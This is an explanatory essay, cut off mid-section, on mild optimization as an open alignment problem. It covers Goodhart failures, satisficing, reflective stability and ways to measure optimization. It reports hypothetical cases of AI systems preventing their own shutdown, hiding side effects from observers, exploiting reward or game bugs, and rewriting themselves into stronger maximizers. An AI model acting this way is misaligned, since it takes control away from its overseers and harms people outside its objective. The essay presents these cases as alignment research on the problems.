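# Mild optimization as an open problem in AI alignment

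## What problem does mild optimization name?

Mild optimization is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The problem is how to build a system that pursues a goal well enough and then stops, without searching for the most extreme way to raise its score. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, gives the usual example, in which a very capable AI is asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer would stop after painting the car, while an AI without that restraint might go on to fill whole galaxies with pink cars.

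No human painter would take the order that way. But the standard mathematical recipe for a goal-directed machine contains nothing that corresponds to "enough".

### Why a maximizer goes to extremes

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, explained the recipe with the scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Mickey first writes an objective, a function that gives every outcome a score. Say the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The broom's program cannot know for certain what an action will lead to, so for each action *a* it multiplies the score U of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

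E[U | a] = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Decision theorists call U a utility function and the sum the expected utility. With scores of 1 and 0, the sum is the probability that the cauldron ends up full. The program then searches the available actions for one with a high expected score. A maximizer is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for high-scoring options. Picking the best of a trillion plans applies far more of it than picking the better of two.

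The broom floods the room even though its task is only to fill one cauldron. Suppose its program puts the probability that the cauldron is full at 99.9%. Another bucket would raise that probability a little, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might require water slightly above the brim, and the objective has no penalty for adding it. Soares points out that the goal itself has a ceiling, but maximizing the *expectation* of reaching it makes the task open-ended.

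The extra effort can also go into preventing the people in charge from intervening. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2016), a conference talk, describes a robot whose goal is to put a sandwich in a room. Walking over and making one succeeds 99.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, a person might step in and switch the robot off, so a plan that also prevents this could raise the success rate to 99.9999%. A maximizer would choose that plan even though its program contains no malice.

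This matters mainly because the objective is in practice a proxy, a measurable stand-in that doesn't capture everything the designers care about. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, relayed an example from robotics. Researchers showed a robot how to put a block in a slot, trained it to recognize success, and then trained it to produce whatever it would recognize as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where the camera images showed it in the slot. The researchers apparently fixed this by adding data on the positions of the robot's joints.

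A gap between proxy and goal can lead to extremes, not just small errors. The explanation that alignment researchers quote most comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When an objective depends on only some of the world's variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and one of those may be something people care about.

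In a toy example, an agent divides 100 units of a resource between *x*, which its objective counts, and *y*, which it leaves out, while the true value to people is √x + √y. An agent that maximizes *x* puts all 100 units there, because every unit moved from *y* to *x* raises its score, and the true value is 10. An agent that settles for *x* = 90 leaves 10 units for *y*, which lowers its score by a tenth but raises the true value by more than a quarter, to about 12.6.

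The variables go to extremes because they compete for the same resources, and an optimizer will give up any amount of something its objective omits for the smallest gain in something it includes. *Edge instantiation*, a related article, applies this to an AI that maximizes the number of smiling faces. The best solution is to make the faces as tiny as possible, because more of them then fit. This result depends on optimization, not just vague wording. A random pick from everything that counts as a smile might be surprising, but the highest-scoring solution tends systematically to be extreme. The basic case for mild optimization is that if hard selection drives a system to extremes, softer selection may keep it among ordinary solutions, even when the objective is wrong.

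### Four ways a proxy can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Alignment researchers use "Goodhart's law" for the wider pattern in which a proxy stops tracking the goal because somebody optimizes it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the pattern into four kinds. Its basic model has a true goal G, a proxy M, and a regulator who admits only states of the world where M is at least a threshold *c*. Raising *c* applies more pressure.

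Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that the four kinds tend, roughly speaking, to appear one after another as optimization grows stronger.

| Kind | How the proxy fails | Example | When it tends to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for the error in it | A team that drafts basketball players on height alone gets less skill than the heights suggested | With any selection at all |
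| Causal | Pushing the proxy up does not push the goal up, because the link between them did not run that way | Carrying an umbrella to make it rain | At somewhat higher levels, when an agent intervenes on the proxy |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur under conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in storms beyond its design limit, so its readings stop predicting damage | Under strong optimization, often without warning |
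| Adversarial | An agent with different goals manipulates the proxy | A bounty on dead cobras leads people to breed cobras | Last, when a search is powerful enough to turn up adversaries |

The ranking fits an optimizer's own search better than human institutions. For example, in a story from colonial India that may not be true, a few people bred cobras to collect a bounty on them, which didn't take a powerful optimizer.

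Regressional failure is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, but it often does little harm. Suppose M = G + error, where G and the error are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of G at a given M is then M/2, so an option that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1, and one that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. Anyone who takes high scores at face value will be disappointed on average, but the option with the top score is still the best choice, so this model gives no reason to optimize less strongly.

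The advice also depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of goal and error, and finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the error is normally distributed. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge true values, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scores. Intuitively, an enormous score then almost always comes from one enormous error. Whether hard optimization is harmless or ruinous can therefore depend on the far tail of the error, which ordinary testing samples least.

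*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates causal failure with language models. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. A model that scores answers may learn to reward length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Moderation can also help with causal failure. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a regulator uses a model of local wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one area will change the wind and invalidate the model, so an extreme intervention can achieve less than a moderate one.

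Mild optimization mainly targets extremal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this failure can happen. In the first, the designers fitted too simple a model. For example, a low-degree polynomial may match a curve well in the range they observed, but optimization then moves the system into a range where the neglected higher-order terms dominate. In the second, the designers learned the correct relationship for the conditions they saw, but different rules apply beyond some boundary, just as the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

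With both routes, a designer may see no sign of trouble under weak optimization, so a good record at low pressure is little evidence of what will happen at high pressure. In principle, an agent could correct for this by reasoning with a probability distribution that accounts for the risks. *Embedded Agency* questions whether any such distribution can account for the faults of proposals that a search has optimized to score well under that same distribution. Demski and Garrabrant observe that typical options avoid the failure, and that "optimizing too hard" moves away from typical options. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of "too hard". One candidate is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of actions.

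Adversarial failure is the hardest of these to test for. An adversary has reason to behave well until the test is over, and a large and varied enough search space is bound to contain some adversarial strategies. According to the 2022 paper on reward models, such strategies were unlikely to appear in its experiments because its models were too weak, and its results may break down for more capable ones.

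*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes the fourfold scheme. It calls the adversarial category too broad to be of much use and doubts that the original law was about regressional error. The second criticism matters for mild optimization because a designer who faced only regressional error of the normal kind could let the system maximize and discount the scores.

### From agent foundations to task-directed AI

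MIRI's first technical agenda did not list mild optimization. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) divided the work into designing agents that reliably pursue any goal at all, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making agents tolerant of their designers' mistakes. (The agenda came out in December 2014 under another title, according to a later note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).) Soares and Fallenstein did describe the worry behind mild optimization, imagining a superintelligent system that cures cancer by stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, and kidnapping people as test subjects. The closest technical problem they listed was "domesticity", how to give an agent an incentive to have a low impact on the world, which does not settle how hard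 the agent should pursue its goal.

Yudkowsky gave the idea its own entry in his Arbital page of March 2016, among the open problems of what he called a Task AGI. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. A Task AGI carries out limited jobs that its users set, and checks with them along the way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called such a system a genie and contrasted it with a "sovereign", which pursues long-term aims on its own. In MIRI's conference talk, "build a million houses" and "cure cancer" count as tasks, but "learn human values and do what people would approve of on reflection" does not, because it is too abstract to refer to anything definite in the world.

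There were several reasons to want a task-directed system. Its users can answer questions before and during the work, the work has an end, and the system needs no more power than the job requires. Identifying one valuable job and a safe way to do it may also be easier than writing down everything that people value. The larger hope was that task-directed systems might suffice to avert the most urgent global dangers, after which people could develop more ambitious systems under less time pressure. The MIRI speaker listed three assumptions of the program, including that building task-directed AI is wise, and admitted a lack of confidence that all three were true.

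In an instruction like "just paint the cars pink", the hardest part to specify is "just". On Arbital, Yudkowsky listed ways an AI could paint every car on Earth pink and still get the task wrong. It might paint everything in the world, to be sure of covering anything that could count as a car. It might use white paint, which is cheaper and looks pink under the right light. It might build a second AI that paints the cars and then keeps acting after the job is done. Mild optimization was meant to address the part of the problem that comes from excess effort. Yudkowsky asked for a description of an agent that does not try so hard that it finds every loophole in its instructions, and that would not approve of building other agents that try harder.

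The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the whole approach in the comments. He preferred to treat nearly all of these problems as things the system could learn to handle. For example, people would reject plans with huge side effects, and the system would learn to avoid such plans. Researchers could then find out by experiment which lessons were hard to learn and work on those. Yudkowsky did not oppose trying both approaches in parallel, but he feared that the disagreement might not be testable before the stage where failure is fatal. A simple system might appear to learn a concept perfectly because its tests resembled its training. Extremal failure gives that fear some support, since it may not show up at low levels of optimization. But Christiano's reply also has force. He argued that nobody knows in advance which problems a learning system will fail to solve, and that this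 is an empirical question.

### The 2016 agenda

In July 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda and said it would devote about half its time to it. The agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, sets out eight research topics for future systems that resemble those of modern machine learning. Three concern keeping people involved in a system's decisions. The other five concern systems that act without close oversight, and include mild optimization, impact measures (penalties on side effects) and conservative concepts (learned categories that leave out strange edge cases). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), compared the eight topics with those in the 2014 agenda and in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper from a group led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain. Impact measures were another name for domesticity, but mild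 optimization had no counterpart in either document.

Taylor and colleagues introduced the problem with three cases. In the first, the operators tell an AI to make paperclips, and it uses every resource and trick it can find to make as many as is physically possible. In the second, they try to fix this by asking for only 1,000, and the AI uses every resource and trick to make certain that it has made 1,000 and that its sensors have not misled it. In the third, they try penalizing side effects, and the AI puts the same unlimited effort into keeping bystanders from noticing it while it works. Each fix changes the objective, and the AI redirects its full effort to whatever the new objective leaves open. Taylor and colleagues concluded that designers need a way to make the system "not try so hard", so that it uses plans that are "clever enough" without being as clever as possible.

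Taylor and colleagues added that many AI systems of the time were already mild optimizers because they lacked the resources and ability to be anything else. This kind of mildness disappears as systems improve. They gave the example of a program that learns to play a video game from its score. If the program is good enough to find a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the game, so a more capable learner may be less likely to win as its designers intended.

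Engineers sometimes hold systems back on purpose. They stop training early so that a model does not fit the quirks of its training data. Makers of chess programs limit how many moves ahead the program looks, because "challenge the player, but not too much" is hard to write down as an objective. Taylor and colleagues regarded such measures as relevant but ad hoc. They also didn't think it was enough to tell an agent to accept any plan above a set threshold, since the first plan it considers might be an extreme one that clears the threshold easily.

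Taylor and colleagues called mild optimization "a wide-open field of study" and offered some first steps. One was to look for a regularizer, a penalty term added to the objective, that would discourage displays of high intelligence. An agent can satisfy a crude penalty of this kind by being stupid or wasteful, so they wanted one under which the agent still reaches its goal quickly and without wasting resources. This requires some measure of how much optimization an agent is doing, and they knew of no attempt to use such a measure in this way.

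A second suggestion was an experiment. Researchers could build a set of games in the style of old Atari titles, each with deliberate bugs that a sufficiently clever sequence of moves could exploit, and compare methods for building agents that score well without exploiting them. This setup is useful because the designers know where the bugs are, which they would not in the real world. But a method might succeed by learning to recognize that particular set of bugs, so Taylor and colleagues asked for algorithms whose restraint would be likely to carry over to other settings.

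They also proposed extending quantilizers to cases where the trusted set of actions is hard to specify. Their last suggestion drew on a related topic on the agenda, how to remove an agent's incentives to gather power and resources. If an agent were not inclined to modify itself or to hand computation over to other machines, its designers might simply reduce its abilities until it could achieve only good-enough results. Otherwise, a weak agent with a demanding goal would have good reason to make itself stronger.

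## What must a mildly optimizing agent satisfy, and why does satisficing fail?

The simplest way to build "enough" into an objective is to cap it. For example, an agent could score 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing to the score. The cap removes the reason to fill galaxies with pink cars for their own sake, but, as with the broom and the cauldron, it does not limit how much effort the agent puts into the first one.

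### Why a capped goal does not cap effort

Suppose the agent can paint a car and stop, which gives a 0.999 probability that a car is pink. It can also add a second coat, more cameras and a guard, which raises the probability to 0.9999. A maximizer chooses the second plan because its probability is higher, and would do so even if the probabilities differed only in the twentieth decimal place.

The process has no natural end. If each round of extra checking removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of failure, that chance is 10⁻ⁿ after *n* rounds. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. If every plan has an alternative that scores slightly higher and uses slightly more energy, a maximizer will use all the energy it can get.

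An obvious objection is that people also have capped goals and do not behave like this. Someone who has locked the front door may check it once, but not all night, because they have other things to do. An agent with several aims would face the same tradeoff, so the objection is right up to a point. If each round of checking means giving up 10⁻⁶ of utility elsewhere, the sixth round is worth doing, because it adds 9 × 10⁻⁶. The seventh adds only 9 × 10⁻⁷, so the agent stops after six.

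But this depends on what the other aims are. Suppose the agent also scores 1 for owning a genuine designer watch, and any watch might be a fake. With resources for twelve rounds of checking, it does best by using six on the car and six on the watch, which leaves nothing unused. If the other aim is open-ended, such as making as much money as possible, the agent stops checking the car early and uses its remaining resources to make money. Opportunity costs restrain people partly because some of their aims, such as keeping a forest standing, conflict directly with using up every resource. An AI would have that restraint only if its objective included such aims, and designers worry about maximizers because objectives leave things out.

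A deadline works better. If the agent scores 1 for a car that is pink at noon today, nothing it does after noon can raise its score. But it still has reason to do everything it can before noon, and a more capable system can do more in that time. An instruction to bring milk "as soon as possible" sets no deadline, so the agent could fetch the milk and then spend forever confirming that it had.

A repeated goal gives an agent a different reason for restraint. If an agent must make the same number of paperclips every year, seizing the world's resources to check this year's count could lead people to stop next year's production. This deterrent weakens as the agent becomes better able to overcome resistance.

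### Accepting any plan above a threshold

A satisficer changes the decision rule but not the objective. Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s, and Taylor and colleagues credit Bostrom with suggesting it for AI. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent may accept a plan that succeeds with probability 0.999 and has no reason to prefer one that reaches 0.9999, so the rule at least permits it to stop there.

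If the designers ask for the highest *chance* of passing a threshold, they have defined another capped goal, and the agent is back to endless checking. A threshold on the expected score avoids this but can allow absurd gambles when the score has no ceiling. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considered an agent that needs an expected 9 paperclips. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips would pass, because its expected value is 10. The pink-car score never exceeds 1, so an expected-score threshold of 0.95 requires a 95% chance of success.

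Even then, the rule allows extreme plans, which was the objection in MIRI's 2016 agenda. In Taylor and colleagues' example, the operators ask for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% probability of success, and the first strategy the system considers is to make as many as physically possible. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw.

Satisficing works well if the search reaches easy plans before extreme ones, but the rule doesn't specify the order of the search. Suppose that one press of a button would meet the threshold. The agent would satisfice by pressing it, but also by writing an enormous novel first and then pressing it, or by rewriting itself to pursue some unrelated goal under which it would still press it.

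The rule also permits waste. Arbital's *Other-izing (wanted: new optimization idiom)* gives the example of a policy X with an expected utility of 0.98 and a policy Y with an expected utility of 0. A satisficer could choose at random between them, as long as the overall expected utility was at least 0.95. It would have to pick X about 97% of the time (0.95 / 0.98), so it could pick Y the other 3%. Arbital treats this as a needless loss, but Y could also be harmful. An expected utility of 0 means only that no car ends up pink, so a disaster that leaves no cars scores the same as doing nothing.

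### Why a satisficer may turn into a maximizer

Suppose the agent can edit its own code. It considers becoming a maximizer of the same objective and predicts that the maximizer would succeed with probability 0.99999999. That passes the threshold, so the edit is acceptable.

Armstrong argues in the 2011 essay that this option is nearly always available. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes does not. So putting a maximizer in charge gives at least as high an expected utility as leaving the satisficer in charge, unless other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. If the satisficer's own strategy is complicated and editing itself into a maximizer is simple, the edit is the easier way to reach its threshold.

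The word "want" in the essay's title is too strong for most cases. Commenters objected that a satisficer which already expects to pass its threshold has no reason to change, and the argument shows only that it has no reason not to change. But one commenter also described a case where it does have a reason. Sally, who needs an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she turns down the 9.

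As a satisficer, Sally would accept the 9 because it meets her threshold, so her expectation before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer, she would hold out for the 10, and her expectation would be 9. She can meet her threshold before the toss only by rewriting herself. A satisficer that chose whole strategies in advance could plan to refuse the first offer without rewriting itself, but in this game it would then be acting as a maximizer.

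An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve building a successor that makes decisions the same way, and reflectively stable if it would approve *only* such successors. Arbital's *Reflective stability* applies the stronger property to an agent "in some regard", so an agent might be stable in its goal but not in some other feature of its thinking. The page classes satisficers as consistent but not stable, because they would approve building maximizers as well as other satisficers. Stability preserves a feature whether it is good or bad. A paperclip maximizer, for example, is stable in its goal because building a successor with a different goal would normally mean fewer paperclips.

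Armstrong's later *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017) argues that satisficers are not even consistent, because they sometimes prefer to become maximizers. The two verdicts are compatible if consistency depends on the situation. A satisficer approves a satisficing successor when it expects that successor to pass the threshold, and in Sally's game no satisficing successor passes it.

Forbidding the agent to edit itself would not be enough, because it could build a maximizer as a separate machine. It is also hard to define what counts as building one. Even a thermostat holds part of the world at a chosen value, and an agent might combine many such small devices and procedures without building a complete second agent. Some of the maximizing could also happen in individual steps of the original agent's reasoning.

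### Two attempted repairs

A meliorizer has a current policy and replaces it only with one that has a higher expected utility. If its plan for painting a car has a 0.96 chance of success and it finds one with a 0.97 chance, it switches. This is practical for an agent with limited computing power because it only has to compare two policies at a time. But a meliorizer never turns down a further improvement, however high its current expected utility, so it is not mild. According to Arbital, it is reflectively consistent but probably not stable, because becoming a maximizer may have a higher expected utility than staying a meliorizer.

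The other repair adds an upper limit. Armstrong's 2017 essay describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which acts to keep its expected utility between two bounds. In general it will not turn itself into a maximizer of its original objective, because that might take it above the upper bound. It might still become a maximizer of something else, such as a function that assigns maximum utility to any result within the bounds. Armstrong did not consider the design directly useful, and the pink car example shows one reason. If the bounds are 0.95 and 0.97, the ordinary plan, which succeeds with probability 0.999, exceeds the upper bound. The agent would have to spoil the plan, for instance by deliberately failing about 3% of the time, whereas a satisficer would be allowed to do so but not required to. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* pursues a related approach, in which the agent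 aims for a target expected value and has no utility function.

### The requirements

Arbital's "other-izer" problem is to find an alternative to maximizing, satisficing and meliorizing that makes sense for an agent with limited resources and is at least reflectively consistent, preferably reflectively stable. For mild optimization, how hard the agent tries should also be adjustable. Combining these criteria with the aims of MIRI's 2016 agenda and the failures above gives seven requirements.

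1. An agent with limited computing power can use the rule. Real agents cannot calculate the expected utility of every possible action, so strict maximization is not an option for them either. This requirement is informal, and Arbital does not specify a limit.
2. The rule is reflectively stable. Mildness is of little use if the agent's next version lacks it. Researchers have stated this requirement formally, though in more than one way.
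3. The rule has a mildness parameter, an adjustable setting for how hard the agent optimizes. Particular designs have precise settings, but a general statement would need an agreed measure of optimization. The satisficer shows why a setting alone is not enough, since lowering its threshold admits weaker plans without excluding any extreme ones.
4. The agent gets no credit for handing hard optimization to another system. A clever but lazy person might build an AI to do a job because that is less work than doing it. The second system's optimization should count against the first, even if building it was easy, and so should any optimizing process that the agent sets off as a side effect. A helper that is itself mild might be acceptable. This requirement is informal.
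5. The agent avoids extremal Goodhart failures. This is partly formal. Researchers have mathematical models of the failure, but to check a real system against them, designers would need to know the true goal on options that nobody has tried.
6. The agent is still useful. Without this requirement, a machine that never does anything would be an excellent mild optimizer. A minimum expected score is easy to write down, but whether the score reflects useful work is an informal judgment.
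7. The rule still works as the agent becomes more capable. Taylor and colleagues considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system's ignorance of a fact it could discover, or on its failure to think of some strategy. This, too, is informal.

The last requirement explains why satisficing can look better in tests than it is. A weak satisficer may choose easy plans only because it cannot find any others.

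### Does stability force an agent to maximize?

Reflective stability may conflict with mildness because, according to a long-standing argument, agents that are not expected-utility maximizers tend to become maximizers. In *Closest stable alternative preferences* (2015), Armstrong called it "almost a theorem" that maximizers are stable when they can modify themselves, and listed many exceptions. The essay also describes a pressure on other agents to become maximizers, because agents with inconsistent preferences can lose resources. For example, suppose someone prefers bread to chocolate, an apple to bread, and chocolate to an apple. Starting with chocolate, they pay a little to trade for bread, then for an apple, then for chocolate again, and end up poorer with the same food. This pressure is strong for an agent that makes trillions of related decisions and absent for one that makes a single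 decision in its life.

People disagree about how much of this has been proved. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the theorems usually cited do not show that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid the risk of choosing strategies plainly worse than others available to it. In the best-known of these theorems, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer if and only if its preferences obey certain axioms, but the theorem gives no reason why an agent should obey them.

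*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* offers a proof that does not rely on money or on losses. (In an older relative, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond argued from decision trees, diagrams that branch at each choice and each chance event.) The newer proof starts from a finite set of outcomes. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and a scenario is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action the agent can take. The number of actions is fixed, finite and at least two. The theorem then has two assumptions:

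- Consequentialism: the agent's choice, which may be random, depends only on the list of lotteries. This is a weak condition in one sense, because an agent that always takes the first action meets it.
- Reflective stability: a leader chooses a successor, who will face one of several scenarios with known probabilities. If some candidate would produce the same distribution of outcomes as the leader in every scenario, the leader's choice must give the same overall result as picking that candidate.

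By the theorem, a consequentialist agent is reflectively stable for any number of scenarios if and only if it maximizes expected utility and breaks ties using a fixed order of further utility functions.

The force of the proof comes from combining the two assumptions. The leader has to choose a successor by the same rule it uses for everything else, so it can consider only the overall lottery that each candidate would bring about, and not how the candidate decides. A satisficer shows the difficulty. Let the only outcomes be "a car is pink" and "no car is pink", so that a single probability describes each lottery, and let the satisficer take the first option that reaches 0.95. In scenario A its options are 0.96 and then 0.99, and it takes 0.96. In scenario B they are 0.99 and then 0.96, and it takes 0.99. In scenario C both options are 0.96. Now give it two choices of successor:

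| Possible scenarios, equally likely | First candidate | Second candidate | Stability requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Decides like the leader: average of 0.96 and 0.99 = 0.975 | Takes 0.96 both times: 0.96 | The first candidate |
| A and C | Takes 0.99 in A and 0.96 in C: 0.975 | Decides like the leader: 0.96 both times | The second candidate |

The leader faces the same list in A and B, 0.975 followed by 0.96, so a consequentialist must choose the same way in both cases and will be wrong in one. The satisficer takes the first candidate each time. In B, this hands control to a successor that takes 0.99 where the satisficer would have taken 0.96 itself, which is a small step toward maximizing.

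The general proof extends this conflict to any agent that could have shifted its result in opposite directions in two different scenarios. The only agents left always choose the lottery farthest in a single direction, and a direction in the space of lotteries amounts to a utility function. With just two outcomes, the only stable rules are to always take the highest chance of a pink car or always take the lowest. Conversely, a maximizer loses nothing by choosing a successor like itself, because a choice that is best in every scenario is also best on average.

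A stable agent therefore never chooses at random between options that lead to different results. This is a problem for quantilizers, which choose at random by design.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem narrows where a solution can lie but does not rule one out, partly because it does not fix the utility function. A stable agent could maximize a function that subtracts a penalty for energy or effort. It might then stop after painting one car, but it would still apply its full optimization pressure to the combined score, and would exploit any flaw it found in how that score measures effort.

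The assumption of consequentialism leaves designers more room. A designer might want an agent to judge a plan by its origin as well as its predicted results, for example by rejecting a plan found through an enormous search but accepting one with the same predicted results that a person suggested. The theorem does not cover such an agent. Including a plan's history in its outcome to bring the agent back under the theorem conflicts with the proof, which must be able to attach any lottery to any action. If climbing a mountain is both an action and part of an outcome, the proof would require a scenario in which climbing the mountain leads with certainty to not having climbed it.

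The theorem also requires more stability than mild optimization needs, because the leader must preserve its results in full. Arbital's definition allows an agent to be stable in its mildness alone, so a mild agent could accept a successor that painted cars quite differently, provided the successor was also mild. I find no contradiction between this weaker property and the proof.

Such a test is difficult to apply in practice because the agent has to recognize when it is creating a successor and tell whether that successor is mild. This solution therefore depends on solving the problem of outsourced optimization. Armstrong warned in 2011 that only "exceedingly well programmed criteria" would keep a satisficer from turning itself into a maximizer or doing something similar.

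Even maximizers need favorable conditions to be stable. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that use updateless decision theory. Such agents act as they would have wanted to commit to acting before they learned what situation they were in. The paper proves that one version, which chooses its responses to all possible situations together, never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its expected utility depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks. This result is weaker than stability, since the agent might be indifferent to a change. The condition also matters for mild optimization, because designers who scored an agent on how much it searched would be deliberately violating that condition.

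Choosing every response in advance is also unrealistic for an agent with limited computing power. A second version of the theory chooses one response at a time, but this agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter offers the agent a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is now the second round, and offers the buttons again. The agent earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it believes it probably presses red in the other round, it does best to press red now, and ends up with $5. Such an agent could gain by changing itself into one that plans both presses together. Demski and colleagues rule out cases like this by assumption, and they call the resulting theorem unsatisfying because it depends too heavily on that assumption. Reflective stability is therefore hard to achieve with limited computing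 power, even when mildness isn't required.

Armstrong suggested in the 2015 essay that when a design is unstable, researchers should ask what stable design the agent would turn into, whether that design would keep the properties they wanted, and whether they could build it directly. For traditional satisficers, the first question has no clear answer, because they could converge to vastly different kinds of behavior, with essentially nothing to constrain which.

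## Can the strength of optimization be measured?

In MIRI's 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues proposed penalizing an agent for optimizing too hard, but they could not say how, because it was "not yet clear how to measure optimization". They needed a number that rises when an agent tries harder at a particular task. Researchers have several candidates, but most measure how good the result was or how capable the agent is.

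### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky proposed a measure in the essay *Optimization* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then find the share that ranks at least as high as the outcome the agent achieved. A small share means that the agent hit a target that chance would rarely hit. A logarithm converts the share to bits:

optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

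Optimization can be measured in bits, based on the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Each halving of that share adds one bit. For example, a safe with a six-digit code has a million combinations, and only one works. Someone who opens it has reached a one-in-a-million outcome, which is −log₂(1/1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits of optimization.

A thief who tries every code and an owner who reads the code off a note both get 20 bits, so the measure does not capture effort. A commenter on the essay pointed out that if nobody counts the time, resources or number of attempts, the "best" method is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky accounted for effort separately, by defining intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. In a follow-up, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he answered a similar comment by saying that difficulty depends on who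 is searching. A problem that one mind solves with a short program may be too hard for another.

The number of bits also depends on a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without the agent. If the factory would otherwise have picked one of 1,024 colors at random, a pink car counts as 10 bits of optimization. If the owner would otherwise have tossed a coin between pink and blue, it counts as 1 bit. Compared with random arrangements of the car's atoms, any car that runs counts as an enormous number of bits.

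*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests measuring optimization against a reference agent, for example one that always takes a "null action". This makes the comparison explicit, but someone still has to choose the reference agent. If the reference is an agent that does nothing, a self-driving car on a highway would count as a strong optimizer just for staying in its lane, because doing nothing would lead to a crash.

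Another limitation is that the measure uses only the ranking of outcomes. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely and pay $0, $1, $2 and $3. Getting the best one counts as 2 bits of optimization, and would still count as 2 bits if it paid $1 million. Yudkowsky also accepted that nobody could calculate exact values for the vast majority of real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to approximate.

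### Measures of capability and influence

The 2016 agenda mentioned two existing metrics for "something like optimization capability". One comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and in which total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, while a crude program that learns a little from experience in every environment scores higher. Nobody can compute K exactly, and the ranking of agents can change with the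 programming language used to define K.

This formula barely measures how much effort an agent puts into a given task. If the shortest description of a car-painting job takes 1,000 bits, the agent's behavior on that job can change its score by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A penalty on Υ would therefore push the agent to do badly in simple environments and leave it free to go to extremes when painting the car. Legg and Hutter also reject including resource use in the definition. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

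The other metric is empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce it in *Empowerment* with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry to its own later sensor readings. When the result of each action is certain, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A robot that can reach eight distinguishable positions has 3 bits of empowerment, even if it stands still.

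Empowerment therefore depends on the agent's situation, not on what the agent does or wants. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show that an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment may choose an interface that gives the person huge influence over things they don't care about, rather than one that lets them reach every goal. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) divides empowerment by energy, but this still measures the influence available per joule, not how much of it the agent uses on a task.

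A newer measure gets closer to effort by separating it from capability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's performance R with the performance R₀ of random actions and the performance R* that the model could reach by fully using its abilities:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

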